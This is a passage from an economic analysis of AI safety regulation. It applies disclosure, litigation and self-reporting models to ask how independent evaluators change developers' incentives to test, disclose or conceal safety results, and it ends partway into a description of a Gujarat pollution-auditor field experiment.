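An AI developer can take the plaintiff's place in this model. Before any tests, the regulator gives the system a 40% chance of being safe. The developer can run one test, which returns a result 80% of the time. When it does, the result is right 80% of the time.

The probability of a favourable result is 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.352. After such a result, the probability that the system is safe rises to (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73.

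Suppose first that the standard of proof, the probability of safety that the regulator requires for approval, is 0.5. Without an evaluator, the developer gets approval if and only if its test is favourable, so the test is worth 35% of the value of approval.

Next, add an evaluator with an equally good and independent test, which publishes whatever it finds. The developer must decide whether to test before it knows the evaluator's result. There are three possibilities:

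- The evaluator's result is favourable. The regulator approves even if the developer shows nothing. If it suspects the developer of hiding a bad result, it still puts the chance of safety at 0.53.
- The evaluator's result is unfavourable. A favourable result from the developer only cancels it out, which returns the chance of safety to 0.4, and the regulator refuses.
- The evaluator has no result, which happens 20% of the time. A favourable result from the developer now wins approval.

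The developer's test therefore makes a difference with probability 0.352 × 0.2 = 0.07. The test's value has fallen from 35% of the value of approval to 7%, so a developer whose test costs between 7% and 35% of the value of approval will stop testing.

Kim's judge always uses a standard of 0.5, because she considers both mistakes equally bad. A regulator that considered approving an unsafe system nine times as bad as refusing a safe one would set the standard at 0.9. One favourable result would then not be enough, because it raises the chance of safety only to 0.73. Without an evaluator, the developer's test could never win approval, so it would be worth nothing.

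With an evaluator, there are two tests. If both return a result, both results are favourable with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for a safe system and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for an unsafe one. After two favourable results, the probability that the system is safe is (0.4 × 0.64) / (0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.04) = 0.91, so the regulator approves it. Allowing for tests that return no result, the probability of two favourable results is 0.8 × 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.04) = 0.18. The regulator would not have approved the system on the evaluator's result alone, so the developer's test is now worth 18% of the value of approval.

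The standard of proof can therefore reverse the evaluator's effect. At a standard of 0.5, the evaluator's result replaces the developer's, but at 0.9 the regulator needs both.

The regulator's initial belief can have the same effect. Suppose it thinks the system has a 0.75 chance of being safe and keeps the standard at 0.5. Without an evaluator, it approves the system regardless of what the developer does, so the developer gains nothing by testing. An unfavourable result from an evaluator would lower the chance of safety to 0.43, and the developer could then regain approval with a favourable result of its own. This happens 10% of the time. The developer is then like Kim's defendant, who hires an expert only to answer the other side's.

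| Chance of safety before tests | Standard of proof | Value of developer's test, no evaluator | Value with evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.5 | 35% | 7% |
| 0.40 | 0.9 | 0% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

In this example, crowding out therefore occurs only if the regulator would refuse approval without evidence but grant it after a single good result. The last row most closely matches settings where a company is allowed to release a system unless someone finds a problem. In those settings, an evaluator gives the company a new reason to test.

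The regulator's expectations also affect the developer's incentive to test. If the standard is 0.6 and the regulator expects the developer to have tested, it will refuse a silent developer even after a favourable result from the evaluator, because 0.53 is below the standard. The developer's test is then worth 25% of the value of approval, compared with 7% if the regulator does not expect one. A regulator could therefore limit crowding out by saying in advance that it will hold a missing test against the developer.

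### Whether the regulator gains

At a standard of 0.5, the regulator makes the wrong decision 24% of the time if it has only the developer's test or only the evaluator's, and 21% of the time if it has both. If the developer's test costs 20% of the value of approval, the developer never runs it when there is an evaluator, so the regulator pays for an evaluator without making better decisions.

An evaluator can also make the regulator's decisions worse. If the evaluator gets a result only half the time, the developer's own test is worth 18% of the value of approval. A developer whose test costs 25% of that value would have run it without an evaluator but now doesn't. The regulator then has only the evaluator's weaker test and makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, up from 24%. This differs from Kim and Koh's overall result because the example makes the evaluator worse than the developer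 at finding evidence, as an outsider usually is with training records.

At a standard of 0.9, the regulator gains from having both tests. Out of 100 systems, 40 are safe and 60 are unsafe. The regulator refuses all of them with only one test, but with both it approves about 16 of the safe systems and one or two of the unsafe ones.

The example also shows how an evaluator can give a developer a reason to hide results, as Kim and Yoon's parties do. At a standard of 0.5 without an evaluator, a developer with an unfavourable result gains nothing by hiding it, because the regulator refuses approval either way. With an evaluator, a developer that hides its unfavourable result has a 23% chance of winning approval through a favourable result from the evaluator.

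Requiring developers to disclose every result would prevent them from hiding unfavourable ones but could also deter them from testing, so the rule is much safer if they are also required to test. If the developer had to show its unfavourable results, there would be a 7% chance that the evaluator would find nothing and the developer's test would win approval, and a 10% chance that the test would cancel out a favourable result from the evaluator. On balance the test would lower the developer's chance of approval by 3 percentage points, so it would not run the test even for free. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, point to an earlier model with the same problem, in which forcing drug companies to publish their trials deters them from running any.

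As with disclosure, the regulator can do better by letting the developer respond to the evaluator. At a standard of 0.5, a developer that sees the evaluator's report first will test only if the evaluator found nothing, but its test is then again worth 35% of the value of approval. At 0.9, it will test only after a favourable report, when its test is worth 51%. Developers run fewer tests, but they run them where the result could change the decision. However, a test run in response to a report comes too late to replace checks during training, when problems would be cheapest to fix.

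These figures rest on three questionable assumptions, the first of which is that the two tests are independent. If both used the same questions and the same methods for drawing out the model's abilities, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and a second favourable result would add little. Crowding in at 0.9 would then disappear. Kim reports that in his earlier model, where both parties draw on the same source of evidence, only one of them looks for it. An evaluator that wants developers to keep testing should therefore use different questions and methods from theirs.

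The second is that the developer can run only one test. If the regulator could verify that a developer had run exactly two independent tests, two favourable results would meet the standard of 0.9 without an evaluator, though the developer would have to pay for both tests. If the regulator cannot verify the number of tests, it has reason to discount the developer's results, and an evaluator's result is stronger evidence because the developer did not select it.

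The third is that winning approval is the only reason to test. Developers also test to find out whether their product works, to avoid lawsuits, and because their staff don't want to cause a disaster. With an evaluator present, the developer would still pay up to 7% of the value of approval for its test, which is $70 million if approval is worth $1 billion. Developers would therefore still run most tests of a finished model. The tests at risk are those that cost much more than the bill once delays and legal exposure are counted.

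### One expert's effort and another's

A regulator may attach stricter conditions to systems it trusts less, rather than simply approving or rejecting them. Every increase in its estimate of a system's safety then helps the developer a little. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) study this case in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*. Several experts each decide how much to spend on looking for evidence, and can then hide what they find. Each expert's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the decision-maker's estimate.

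Kartik and colleagues find that the more one expert invests in evidence, the less the others want to, even when the experts are on opposite sides. The decision-maker may therefore prefer to hear from only one biased expert even when others are available, because one well-informed expert can be more useful than several who have gathered little evidence.

The numbers from the example help to explain why. Suppose the regulator expects the developer to test, and the test would in fact come out favourable. If the developer runs it and discloses the result, the regulator's estimate is 0.73, and an evaluator's report will not change that on average. If the developer doesn't run it, the regulator suspects a hidden bad result and its estimate is 0.22. An evaluator's report would raise that to 0.34 on average, because the system is probably safe and the evaluator will often find that out. The developer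 therefore loses less by skipping the test when there is an evaluator. The difference between the estimates with and without the test, multiplied by the 0.352 chance of a favourable result, gives the value of testing, which is 0.18 without an evaluator and 0.14 with one.

This fall is much smaller than the one from 35% to 7%, but it does not depend on the standard of proof, because this model has none. Kartik and colleagues note that the assumption of proportional payoffs is key to their analysis. It rules out the case that produced crowding in, where the regulator needs two favourable results before it will approve. Their result therefore applies better to a regulator that adjusts conditions by degrees than to one that approves or refuses.

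Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study senders who already hold evidence. They find that additional senders reduce each sender's disclosure when disclosing is costly and increase it when concealing is costly. An additional sender always helps the decision-maker when concealing is costly, but can leave the decision-maker worse off when disclosing is costly. The cost of concealment can be a fine, a loss of reputation or a bad conscience, and the direction of the effect depends on whether it outweighs the cost of disclosure.

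A developer that knows its system is worse than the regulator would infer from silence expects an evaluator to lower the regulator's estimate. This makes silence less attractive and disclosure more likely. The situation arises only if concealment has some disadvantage for the developer, since otherwise it would stay silent until its own estimate equalled the regulator's.

In Xu and Suen's model, raising the cost of concealment makes senders put less effort into looking for evidence, because some of what they find will hurt them. The decision-maker then has more reason to believe a sender who claims to have found nothing. Under one common assumption about the cost of investigation, a single sender hides bad results more often as the cost of concealment rises. When the model has two senders, each investigates less than a single sender would.

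### What an opponent adds

The traditional case for partisan evidence is that each side will reveal what the other would rather hide. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine this idea for parties with verifiable evidence in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, because she can draw the right conclusions from what the parties withhold. If she is not, competition does not generally lead the parties to reveal all the evidence, but it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed, since any evidence that hurts one of them then helps another.

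*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes a related argument about effort. As Kim summarises it, the paper compares one investigator who looks for evidence on both sides of a question with two who each take one side. Investigators earn a reward only if the decision moves away from the status quo. A single investigator who has found evidence for one side has no incentive to find evidence for the other, because the two would cancel out and leave the status quo in place. When there are two investigators, each gains by finding evidence for their own side, so hiring two advocates is a cheaper way to get both sides investigated. *Partisan Advocates* extends this work to contracts that also pay for the information itself, and again finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

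This is a weaker criticism of neutral evaluators than it may seem, because the single investigator in Dewatripont and Tirole's model is paid according to the decision, whereas a government can pay an evaluator a fixed budget whatever it finds. A fixed budget removes the reason to avoid contradictory evidence, but also any financial reason to search hard for evidence. In *Optimal Resort to Court-Appointed Experts*, Lambert and Oytana (2019) instead assume that these experts care about their reputation and about finding the truth. An AI evaluator's staff presumably care about both, but how much effort this produces depends on the institution.

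The harder problem is that these arguments rely on an opposing party. In a trial, the defendant wants to expose the weaknesses in the plaintiff's case and can usually hire an equally good expert. An AI developer seeking approval often has no comparable opponent. Competitors and people who fear the system might want approval refused, but they can't run tests on an unreleased model or search its training logs, so they couldn't produce a bad result from those logs if the developer hid it.

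Milgrom and Roberts's argument doesn't apply if only one side has access to the evidence. Xu and Suen similarly note that much of the wider literature assumes competing parties draw on the same information. An independent evaluator can supply some of the missing evidence, but it typically has less access than the developer and less motive to find flaws than an opponent.

To give the developer an opponent, a regulator could commission a team to make the strongest case against approval, give it the same access as the developer's own staff, and reward it for finding confirmed flaws. Dewatripont and Tirole's reasoning supports this approach. The team's bias would do limited harm, since the developer has a strong incentive to supply the favourable evidence the team leaves out. However, Kartik and colleagues' 2017 result suggests that the team's work could still lead the developer to investigate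 less. The arrangement would fail if the developer controlled what the team could see.

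## Models of approval and penalties

In the models of disclosure and litigation, the worst consequence of an unfavourable result is that the developer loses its approval. In practice, a regulator may also fine the developer or withdraw a system already on sale, and people harmed by the system may use the evidence in court. A developer therefore has to consider the consequences of a bad result both before and after it runs the test.

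Economists worked out these incentives for polluters and drug companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how much AI companies choose to invest in safety, but not whether they choose to disclose information.

### When it pays to report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider someone who has done something harmful and must decide whether to admit it. Let r be the penalty for reporting, s the penalty for staying silent and getting caught, and p the chance of getting caught. Reporting pays if

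r ≤ ps

If the penalty for hiding a danger that is later found (s) is 100, and the chance of it being found (p) is 10%, people will report the danger as long as the penalty for reporting is no more than 10. An independent evaluator raises p. If it examines 40% of systems and finds three-quarters of the dangers in them, p is 30%, and developers will report as long as the penalty for reporting is no more than 30.

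Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the authority should set r, the penalty for those who confess, equal to ps, the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty for those who don't confess. Someone thinking of doing harm then faces the same expected penalty as without a reporting scheme, so the scheme doesn't weaken deterrence, and the authority saves the cost of investigating people who have already confessed. Kaplow and Shavell also think the discount for confessing should shrink as the authority's evidence grows. On that reasoning, a developer that reports a danger before the evaluator starts work should pay less than one that reports when the evaluator is about to find it.

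Many people don't report, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons. The discount may be too small, which they think is common in practice. Some people underestimate the penalty or the risk of getting caught, and others know the risk is low in their case. Some don't know they have anything to report, like a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A developer that has never tested for a danger is in the same position, and it may prefer not to test.

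### Choosing not to look

Suppose an AI system has a danger that its developer could discover with a free test. A developer that finds the danger pays 20 if it reports the danger, or 100 if it conceals the danger and the regulator finds out. A developer that never runs the test pays 30 if the regulator finds out, because most legal systems treat ignorance more leniently than a cover-up. For simplicity, the example leaves out any benefit to the developer from fixing the danger.

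Without an evaluator, the regulator detects 10% of dangers. A developer that conceals a danger loses 10 on average, which is less than the 20 it would lose by reporting it. If an evaluator raises detection to 30%, the average loss from concealment rises to 30, so a developer that already knows about the danger reports it.

A developer that hasn't yet looked for a danger has a third option, which is to stay ignorant. Its loss is then 3 without an evaluator and 9 with one, the smallest of the three options in both cases. The developer's uncertainty about whether a danger exists doesn't change the ranking, since a one-in-five chance of a danger would divide all these figures by five.

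The evaluator makes testing less attractive to the developer. Without the evaluator, a developer that tested would conceal what it found and be 7 worse off than if it had stayed ignorant. With the evaluator, a developer that tests will report what it finds and be 11 worse off. Suppose testing is worth 8 to the developer for other reasons, such as finding out whether the product works. This developer would have tested without an evaluator but now doesn't. The regulator still learns about more dangers, 30% instead of 10%, but nobody knows about the other 70%, whereas before the developer did. Whether the public is safer depends partly on how often developers used to quietly fix the dangers they concealed.

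A much better evaluator would remove the developer's disincentive to look. Once the chance of detection passes two-thirds, the developer expects to lose more than 20 by not looking, so it does best to look and report. The disincentive is greatest when the chance of detection is 20%, where looking leaves the developer 14 worse off, so a modest improvement to a weak evaluator could be the most harmful kind.

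As in the disclosure models, the results also depend on where the evaluator looks. These figures apply to an evaluator that tests the finished model. One that works from the developer's records will catch concealment but can't find a danger that nobody has written down.

| Developer's choice | No evaluator | Evaluator tests the model | Evaluator reads the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look and conceal | 10 | 30 | 30 |
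| Look and report | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Don't look | 3 | 9 | 3 |

If an evaluator only reads records, a developer that looks for evidence about its own system ends up worse off by 17 than one that stays ignorant. This kind of evaluator gets the most disclosure from developers that already hold evidence, but on its own it gives developers that have none the strongest reason not to produce any.

### Making it worthwhile to look

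The simplest remedy is to lower the penalty for reporting a danger. Looking and reporting has to leave the developer with a smaller loss than concealment (30) or ignorance (9), so a reporting penalty below 9 is low enough. Without the evaluator, it would have to be below 3. The evaluator therefore lets the regulator set a higher penalty for a reported danger without discouraging developers from looking.

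This conflicts with Kaplow and Shavell's rule, which would set the reporting penalty at 30. Their rule works for people who know what they have done. If the regulator applies it to developers who can choose not to know, they will choose not to know. If the regulator lowers the penalty to 8, developers who would have looked anyway face too small a penalty. The regulator has to guess which group is larger. Many AI developers might test a finished model anyway, because they have commercial reasons to do so, but few might search through old training runs.

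Tests also cost money, whether or not they find a danger. If there is a danger one time in ten and a test costs 0.5, the developer spends 5 on average for every danger it finds, so it will test only if the reporting penalty is below 4. If a test costs more than 0.9, the developer won't test even if there is no penalty.

A second remedy is a duty to test. With the reporting penalty still at 20, the regulator has to raise the expected cost of not testing by more than 11. If it notices half of all missing tests, a fine of just over 22 for each one it notices is enough. Missing tests are probably easier to detect than the danger itself, since the regulator can ask for the test report.

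A duty to test gives a developer a reason to look for problems, but it would not work well without an evaluator to give the developer a reason to report them. At 10% detection, a developer that had to test would conceal what it found, because its expected loss is 10 if it conceals and 20 if it reports. An evaluator that reads records would be particularly useful here, because it can see which tests the developer never ran.

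A developer can satisfy a duty to test by running a bad test. A company that would rather not find a dangerous ability can ask its model a few poorly designed questions and submit the result. The regulator would therefore need someone to judge the quality of the tests, perhaps by rerunning a sample. A duty to test also covers only the dangers that somebody thought to list, whereas a low reporting penalty rewards the developer for finding any danger.

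Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, favour a third remedy, which is to make ignorance more expensive. They start from a case in Colorado, where the Coors Brewing Company commissioned a costly review of its own brewery and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. After Coors disclosed this, the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the company's review.

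In their model, a firm that investigates is easier to catch because it creates documents and potential whistle-blowers. Suppose the harm is 100 and the regulator detects it 30% of the time if the firm has investigated and 15% of the time if it hasn't. A fine of 333 costs a firm that investigated but left the problem alone 100 on average, which equals the harm, but it costs a firm that didn't investigate only 50. The firm therefore has two reasons not to investigate. Investigating would make it more likely to be fined for problems that are too expensive to fix. For the other problems, the expected fine it would avoid by fixing them is less than the harm they do.

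Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a fine of 667 for the ignorant firm and 333 for the firm that investigated, so that both expect to pay 100. This seems backwards, since criminal law usually punishes people more if they knew. The regulator also has to know which firm investigated, and it often won't, so Pfaff and Sanchirico look for things it can observe instead.

The regulator could base the fine on how it found the problem. If it found the problem through the firm's internal documents, the firm had probably been investigating, and the regulator should fine it less. The regulator could also base the fine on disclosure, charging 100 for a problem the firm discloses and 667 for one the regulator finds itself. A firm that investigates and hides the result then expects to pay 200, so it discloses. A firm that never investigates expects to pay 100, the same as if it had disclosed a problem, so it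 gains nothing by not investigating.

In the AI example, the same idea would mean penalising a developer as heavily for a danger it never looked for as for one it concealed. A developer would then lose 30 by not looking and 20 by reporting. But a developer may have looked hard and missed the danger, and treating it like one that never tried would be unfair and create a poor incentive. The regulator would have to reserve the heavy penalty for developers that couldn't show records of a serious test.

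Pfaff and Sanchirico are wary of relying on disclosure. A firm might report minor problems in the hope that the regulator will leave it alone and miss the serious ones, and there is some evidence that polluters do this. They also point out that the regulator can't stop inspecting once firms start to report, because firms report under the threat of detection. If that threat also leads AI developers to disclose dangers, an evaluator might find fewer and fewer undisclosed ones and look less useful than it is.

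### Applicants who can give up

Penalties matter most once a system is in use. Before that, the developer may need approval, and it can keep testing until it either has enough evidence or decides that the attempt isn't worth the money. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model this for companies such as drug makers. The company pays for research as it goes, and every result is public. It applies when the probability that the product is good reaches the standard of proof, and gives up when the probability falls so low that more research isn't worth the cost. (They call the body that approves the product the "evaluator", but it does no testing and corresponds to the regulator.)

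In this model, a higher standard for approval makes the developer give up sooner. Suppose an AI system has a 0.5 chance of being safe, each test is right 80% of the time, and each test costs the developer 9% of the value of approval. One favourable result raises the chance of safety to 0.8 and a second raises it to 0.94, while an unfavourable result cancels out a favourable one.

If the standard is 0.8, the developer abandons a system only when unfavourable results outnumber favourable ones by two. If the standard is 0.94, it does so when the difference is only one. The regulator approves far fewer unsafe systems at the higher standard, but the developer also abandons about a quarter of the safe ones.

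Henry and Ottaviani's model has no independent tester, but one can be added to the example. Suppose the standard is 0.94 and the evaluator runs one test of the same quality, at no cost to the developer. If the evaluator goes first, its test completely crowds out the developer's first test. Everything then happens as before, except that the public has paid for one of the tests.

The result is better if the evaluator waits to provide a free test until the developer has raised the probability of safety to 0.8. Because the developer knows the next test will be free, reaching 0.8 is worth more to it, so it now keeps testing after a first unfavourable result.

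| Arrangement | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 0.8, no evaluator | 95% | 24% |
| Standard 0.94, no evaluator | 76% | 5% |
| Standard 0.94, evaluator tests first | 76% | 5% |
| Standard 0.94, evaluator tests last | 91% | 6% |

The gain in the last row is sensitive to the cost of testing. If a test cost 10% of the value of approval instead of 9%, the developer would give up as early as it did without an evaluator. But if a test costs 30%, the developer runs no tests on its own and runs one if an evaluator promises to provide another for free, whichever of them goes first. Smaller companies would be the most likely to respond this way.

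An evaluator could also affect the standard for approval. Henry and Ottaviani find that a regulator that can always ask for more research asks for too much, because the company pays for it. The company expects this and gives up early. The regulator does better if it commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard. An evaluator that keeps raising new questions could make this problem worse, so it would help to tell developers before they start which tests the evaluator will run and what results will be good enough.

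Henry and Ottaviani also find that if research is expensive enough, society does best when the company chooses when to apply and gets a single yes-or-no answer. This result is hard to apply to AI because their calculation adds the company's profit to the approving side's gains and losses but leaves out any harm an unsafe product might do to outsiders.

Results are assumed to be public in this model, but according to Henry and Ottaviani, the outcome would be the same if the company saw them privately and could prove them, as long as the regulator knew how long the research had lasted. Hiding results would then fail for the same reason as in the unravelling argument. An AI regulator usually doesn't know how long the research lasted, so an evaluator that only recorded when each test began and ended would add a lot, possibly more than one that ran a few extra tests.

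In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) add the assumption that the firm knows more about its product than the regulator does from the start. The firm can run up to two public experiments, and at each stage it may submit the product or withdraw it. Firms with the best private information and early results tend to submit first, while weaker ones have to keep experimenting to improve their record. The regulator can discourage the worst products but often can't screen out those just below its standard.

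A long series of tests is stronger evidence of a good product when testing is expensive, because a firm that keeps paying for tests probably believes in its product. The regulator therefore accepts the product. As a result, bad products approved after long testing tend to come from firms for which testing is expensive, while those approved after short testing tend to come from firms for which it is cheap, usually the largest. Carpenter and Ting find support for this pattern in American drug approvals.

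One more run of an automated test costs a large AI company very little, so its willingness to keep testing is weak evidence of what it privately believes. An evaluator with its own view of the system would give the regulator better evidence than the amount of testing the developer submits. But the evaluator would also have to know about the developer's abandoned tests, because the regulator in Carpenter and Ting's model sees every experiment, including the failures.

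### Who pays for a certificate, and how finely it grades

Where no law requires outside testing, an evaluator sees only the systems that developers bring to it. The regulator can then learn something just from a developer's decision to take part, much as it can from disclosure.

In *Certification and Market Transparency*, Stahl and Strausz (2017) compare seller-paid with buyer-paid certification and find that certification gives the market more information when sellers pay. Sellers use certificates to prove that their products are good, so those with good products buy them, and everyone can infer that uncertified products are bad without testing them. A buyer pays for a test to check a claim it doubts. If buyers checked every product, bad sellers would stop making false claims, and checking would become a waste of money. Buyers therefore check only some of the time, and some bad products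 get through.

The apparent case for developer-hired auditors treats a regulator that pays for its own tests as the buyer. This argument assumes that the certifier is honest whoever pays it. The regulator could keep most of the benefit by charging the developer a fee and choosing the evaluator itself. The argument also assumes that the developer already knows how safe its system is. A developer that has avoided finding out can't be sure of passing, and if a failed test could be used against it later, it has the same reason to avoid the evaluator as it had to avoid testing.

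How much detail an evaluator publishes also affects participation. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, show that a certifier can inform the public better by publishing less detail. Take the earlier example of costly disclosure, in which safety runs from 0 to 1, and suppose that taking part costs 0.4, perhaps because the developer has to delay its release and open its records. If the evaluator publishes exact scores, only developers with safety above 0.8, twice the cost, take part.

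If the evaluator instead publishes a pass for every system above 0.5, the public estimates that systems that pass average 0.75 and the rest average 0.25. Passing is worth 0.5, which is more than it costs, so every developer above 0.5 takes part. The public can no longer tell a system at 0.6 from one at 0.9, but the average squared error of its estimates falls by half, from 0.043 to 0.021.

Coarse grades are meant to attract developers that would otherwise stay away, so they make sense only if taking part is voluntary and expensive. If taking part costs 0.1, exact scores bring in every developer above 0.2, and a pass mark at 0.5 would discard most of the information those scores provide. A pass mark also gives a developer at 0.6 no reason to improve. A regulator might avoid some of these drawbacks by publishing only whether a developer passed and keeping the exact score for itself, but developers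 would stay away if they thought it would use the score against them.

### Information that a whole industry would rather keep

Regulators need evidence to write rules as well as to judge individual products. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) describes how much of this evidence they have to get from the companies they regulate. When Firestone tyres were bursting on American roads, for example, safety officials had to work out how far heat, underinflation, tyre design or vehicle design was to blame. They also needed to know what manufacturers could do about the problem and what a new rule would cost.

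Coglianese and colleagues see a company's silence as part of a collective-action problem, in which an industry is better off if all its members keep quiet but an individual member may gain by talking. Regulators usually can't pay for information, but they have other ways to persuade companies to share it. Coglianese and colleagues suggest that a degree of "regulatory capture", in which a regulator grows close to a company, can serve the public if the company provides useful information in return.

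An evaluator that works with several AI companies could make this kind of silence harder to maintain. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both exposed their models' reasoning to scoring programs during training. Once one company admits to a mistake like that, an evaluator knows what to ask the others, and their silence is less likely to go undetected. However, the first company to report may be penalized, while its rivals learn what to look for in their own records without being penalized. This is another reason to keep the penalty for reporting low, at least for the first company to report.

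Coglianese and colleagues also argue that regulators should keep some of what they learn confidential, because companies disclose less when everything they say becomes public. In terms of the self-reporting model, bad publicity is part of the penalty for reporting, and confidentiality reduces it. A developer might face a fine of 5 for reporting a danger and lose another 15 in reputation if the regulator published the report. It would then have good reason to look for the danger if it expected confidentiality, but none if it expected publication. However, confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the regulator acted on the report, which is a serious problem if the regulator has grown too close to the company.

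## Laboratory and field experiments

In the disclosure models, the regulator draws the right conclusion when a developer says nothing. If the regulator is too trusting, developers can hide bad results more easily, and an evaluator's effect may differ from what the models predict. Economists can use laboratory experiments to test how people interpret silence, because the experimenter knows what the silent party is hiding.

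### How people read silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had subjects play a game in which a sender with private information chooses whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acts on the sender's disclosure or silence. If unravelling worked, receivers would treat silence as bad news and almost every sender would disclose.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Jin and colleagues also asked subjects about their beliefs, and found that many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld. Many senders seem to have expected lenient treatment and got it, so their silence was not just a mistake.

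Professional regulators might be more sceptical of a developer's silence than laboratory subjects playing for small sums. But the receivers in the laboratory lacked scepticism when they had no repeated feedback, and AI regulators don't get much feedback either. They judge few major systems and may never learn what a silent developer knew. An evaluator that exposed hidden results would provide some of this feedback. Regulators might then become more sceptical over several years, and developers might respond by disclosing more.

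Laboratory receivers who can consult other people seem to be about as naive as those who can't. But an expert adviser could be more useful than a colleague, because the expert knows which tests a competent developer would have run and can point out that one is missing.

The unravelling example, in which a system's safety v runs from 0 to 1, can show how much this might matter. A fully sceptical regulator would get full disclosure there. Suppose instead that its estimate after silence is halfway between 0.5, the average for all systems, and the true average for the silent ones. If developers below t stay silent, their true average is t/2. A developer at the threshold must be indifferent, so

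t = (0.5 + t/2) / 2

which gives t = 1/3. A third of developers hide their results, and the regulator puts their systems at 0.33 when they average 0.17.

An adviser who runs no tests but moves the regulator nine-tenths of the way to the correct estimate lowers the threshold to 0.09. An evaluator that publishes v half the time and leaves the regulator as trusting as before halves the average squared error but doesn't change the threshold. However, the regulator may become more trusting once it has an evaluator. If it then moves only a fifth of the way to the correct estimate, the threshold rises to 0.44.

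| Arrangement | Threshold t | Developers that disclose | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-sceptical regulator alone | 0.33 | 67% | 0.0123 |
| With an adviser who explains silence | 0.09 | 91% | 0.0003 |
| With an evaluator, equally sceptical | 0.33 | 67% | 0.0062 |
| With an evaluator, less sceptical | 0.44 | 56% | 0.0146 |

In the last case, the evaluator exposes half of what developers hide, yet the regulator ends up slightly worse informed than it was on its own. The example makes the adviser look more useful than it may be, because the regulator knows that every developer has evidence. Being more sceptical would help less if many developers really had nothing to show. Still, the example suggests that a government setting up an evaluator should also ask it to report what is missing from the developer's file.

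### Steps of reasoning

Senders may also stay silent because they don't follow the unravelling argument far enough. When disclosure is free, a developer at v = 0.27 needs two steps of reasoning to see that it gains by disclosing. If disclosure costs 0.1, it needs four, because the disclosure threshold falls more slowly, from 0.6 to 0.4, 0.3 and then 0.25.

Economists call the number of steps a person reasons through their level of reasoning. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann used an experiment to test two changes that make the reasoning easier. Some subjects decided essentially in sequence rather than simultaneously, and some paid less to disclose. Each change led to more disclosure, and the group with both disclosed virtually everything.

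A regulator could try something similar by telling developers when their competitors have submitted a given kind of evidence, and by keeping the submission simple. For example, a company deciding whether to disclose a training error would no longer have to guess whether its rivals had disclosed theirs. Large AI companies employ people who can think four steps ahead, so the order of disclosure might affect them less than it affects laboratory subjects, but the effort of submitting evidence would still matter.

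### Who asks the questions

A regulator can also ask for information it hasn't been given. Legal systems do this mainly through adversarial procedures, in which the parties lead the questioning, or inquisitorial ones, in which the judge does. Block, Parker and colleagues (2010), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, compared the two in the laboratory.

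Which procedure brings out more hidden information depends on whether a party has some idea of what its opponent is hiding. If it does, it can ask a pointed question, and it has more to gain from the answer than a judge does. Otherwise it can only ask general questions and may do no better than the judge.

Officials ask AI developers most of the questions, so the procedure is closer to the inquisitorial one. If an official asks whether anything went wrong in training, the developer can leave a lot out. It is much harder to avoid a question about whether any scoring program had access to the model's reasoning, and in what share of episodes. The official needs a clue to ask that question, and an evaluator that has worked with several companies could provide one.

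Sometimes neither procedure reveals the decisive fact, and somebody still has to make a decision. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, use their experimental data to study these cases. They test Shin's hypothesis that decision-makers in the two systems react to missing facts in systematically different ways, and they also examine who gains and who loses. This question matters for AI because a regulator will often have to decide without knowing whether the developer is hiding something. If the regulator treats missing facts as neutral whenever its own staff asked the questions, developers have less reason to answer fully.

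The hidden facts in these experiments already exist, so the results are relevant to disclosure but not to whether a developer would pay for a test. Later experiments on the two procedures have included legal spending, settlements and deterrence.

### The missing laboratory experiment

No experiment appears to have added a neutral informant to a disclosure game, so the crowding-out predictions of Frenkel and colleagues, and of Kim and Koh, have not been tested on people. This is surprising because the experiment would be cheap, although some predictions are much easier to test than others.

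When disclosure is free, an evaluator that finds half of the information the developer already has should reduce the share of informed developers that disclose from 59% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, an experimenter would need about 3,000 decisions by informed subjects in each group, and more if each subject made several decisions.

An experiment with costly disclosure is a better place to start. When disclosure costs 0.1, an evaluator that publishes v half the time should reduce disclosure from 80% to 60%. About 80 decisions in each group would be enough to detect this drop.

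The decision to pay for a test should respond even more strongly. In the litigation example with a standard of proof of 0.5, if the test costs 20% of the prize, subjects who care only about their expected winnings should always buy it when there is no evaluator and never when there is one. At a standard of 0.9 and a cost of 10%, they should do the opposite. Real subjects would not follow these predictions exactly, but a fairly small experiment could show whether the standard of proof reverses the evaluator's effect.

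### Auditors of polluting plants in Gujarat

The best field experiment on independent evaluators concerns factories, most of them textile plants. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Plants normally choose and pay their own auditors, like a developer that hires an auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The changes ran for two years:

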